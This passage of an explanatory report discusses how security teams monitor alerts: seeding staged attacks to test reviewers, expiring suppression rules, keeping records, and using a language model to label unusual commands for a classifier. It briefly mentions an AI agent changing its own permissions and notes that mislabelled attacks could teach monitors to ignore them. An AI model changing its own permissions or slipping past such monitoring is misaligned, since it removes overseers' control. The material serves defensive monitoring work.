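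Measuring one reviewer's performance accurately takes many cases. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 inserted attacks has a measured recall of 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Combining results from many reviewers can reveal smaller effects. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a security research centre, describes a study of threat image projection (TIP) results from working airport screeners. When the workload was high, the share of prohibited items they detected dropped by 2% after ten minutes and then fell faster as the shift went on. A company could use similar data to decide when its reviewers need a break.

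Inserted threats may also help people find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a target, the letter T, among shapes resembling an L. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a target. In another round, the researchers added 50 displays, most of them with a target, and showed the students the right answer after each. The students then found more targets in the ordinary displays, a large effect by psychologists' usual standards. Their false alarms stayed about as rare, but they took about 8% longer to decide that a display contained no target.

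The benefit was narrow, however. Students searching for either a T or an O improved more on whichever letter appeared more often in the extra displays. Eye tracking suggested they had learned to look towards shapes like that letter, not to inspect more of the display. Reviewers who practise spotting stolen passwords may therefore get no better at noticing an agent that changes its own permissions.

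Evidence from medicine is less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people check the same images. Test cases may still be useful because double screening is expensive, but a company should not assume that they can replace a second reviewer.

The kind of feedback reviewers get also affects how readily they report threats. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them more willing to report a target, and in one mammography task too willing. Feedback on every ordinary alarm can have the opposite effect, because most of it confirms that reviewers were right to find no threat. It is probably better to give feedback mainly on the inserted cases.

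Reviewers must not be able to recognise the tests. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some projected images look artificial, which could undermine the method. A staged attack from an account with "test" in its name would also look artificial. Since alarms still have to be checked against a list of planned tests, someone other than the reviewer can keep that list and reveal whether an alarm was a test only after the reviewer has decided, as in threat image projection.

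Inserting enough test threats to make threats seem common would add considerably to reviewers' work. Suppose a queue of 1,000 alarms contains one real threat. Raising the share of threats to 10% would take 110 test cases, or 11% more work. The queue would then contain 111 threats, 110 of them tests, and reviewers might start to treat the real one as another test.

### Let rules expire and keep the records

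A suppression rule that is correct when written can be wrong a year later. A radar's clutter map adjusts as the background changes, but a suppression rule stays the same until somebody edits it. Giving each rule an expiry date limits how long a mistake can last. If a rule hides a new kind of attack that first appears at a random point in the rule's life, the attack stays hidden for half that life on average, which is six months for a one-year rule and about six weeks for a 90-day rule.

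Requiring filter rules to be renewed works only if somebody looks at the alarms a rule has closed before renewing it. The company could require the rule's owner to check a fresh sample of 300 closed alarms each time. The owner should be someone who would know when the reason for the rule no longer applies. For example, if a rule ignores traffic from a nightly backup, whoever runs the backup will know when it moves to another server.

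The evidence for giving filter rules expiry dates is indirect. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, detectors tuned on familiar attacks lost about two thirds of their recall on new types, so a rule that is safe now may become unsafe as attacks change. The study did not test whether expiry dates would have helped.

A company with 200 filter rules that each expire after 90 days would have to review two or three a day. If each review covered 300 alarms at 21 seconds per alarm, the work would take about four hours a day. The company could reduce this time by letting rules last longer if they close few alarms or only minor ones.

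Removing a bad rule helps only with future attacks. To find earlier attacks, the company needs the original records, including the events behind the alarms it closed. NORAD could look again for slow objects after the 2023 balloon because it still had its radar data. Old records also let a company check what a new detection rule would have caught.

At a kilobyte per event, a year's records from Canale's simulated company would take up about 150 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Privacy is a harder problem than storage, because records of AI sessions can contain trade secrets and personal details, and a large archive of them would attract thieves.

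Some business customers use AI models under agreements that the provider will keep none of their conversations. This makes it hard for the provider to detect misuse spread over many requests, each of which may look harmless. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a compromise that entered public beta in November 2026. Anthropic's system helps these customers find such misuse while the conversation data stays in their own cloud. The data can be searched again only for as long as the customer keeps it, and an outside investigator would probably need the customer's permission.

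### Learn from harmless anomalies

Companies write suppression rules because their detectors flag unusual but harmless activity as attacks. They would need fewer rules if the detectors were designed with more knowledge of harmless activity. Radar engineers similarly used Goldstein's measurements to learn more about clutter.

A classifier for detecting malicious commands usually learns from simple, common examples of harmless ones, because these are the easiest to collect and label. As a result, it tends to flag complicated harmless commands. *Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning* (2021) addressed this by using anomaly detection to choose unusual commands for human experts to label, and the classifier improved as they labelled more.

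Gelman and Bergeron (2025), in *Sophos AI at Black Hat USA ’25*, replaced most of the experts' work with a language model. They started with about 50 million different commands a day from the security company's records for January 2025. They used three anomaly-detection methods to find the unusual ones, removed near-duplicates, and had OpenAI's o3-mini label each remaining command harmless or malicious. When analysts checked a week of these labels, the "harmless" ones were almost always right. The researchers added the commands labelled harmless to the training data of a separate classifier.

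They tried this with two sets of original training data, and with a scaled-down version of the method that sampled 4 million commands a day. The table gives the classifier's AUROC on difficult cases that experts had labelled, many of them from investigations of real incidents.

| Original training data | No anomalies added | Anomalies from all commands | Anomalies from the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
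| Labels from several sources | 0.614 | 0.894 | 0.806 |
| Labels from simple rules only | 0.707 | 0.769 | 0.708 |

Adding anomalies helped most when the labels came from several sources and made almost no difference when they came from simple rules. On a second test, drawn from the three weeks after the training period, it raised AUROC only from 0.998 to 0.999, so nearly all the benefit came on the difficult cases.

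Gelman and Bergeron say that false alarms fell significantly, but they give no false-alarm rate from before or after the change, and the rate cannot be calculated from AUROC alone. The experiment is therefore good evidence that harmless anomalies can improve a classifier's ranking, but it does not show how many fewer alarms reviewers would have to check.

Sophos' *Three-headed dogs and long tails* describes an August 2026 follow-up that covers three types of data and adds unusual malicious examples as well as harmless ones. It uses a separate prompt for each label, one leaning towards "malicious" and the other towards "harmless". It reports high precision for both labels, but again no false-alarm rate.

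The method can also hide threats, because if the language model labels an attack harmless, the classifier may learn to ignore similar attacks. There is also no suppression rule to review or let expire. At 99.9% precision, 100,000 new "harmless" labels would still include 100 malicious commands. Before replacing the old classifier, a company can run its staged attacks through both versions and look for any that only the old one catches.
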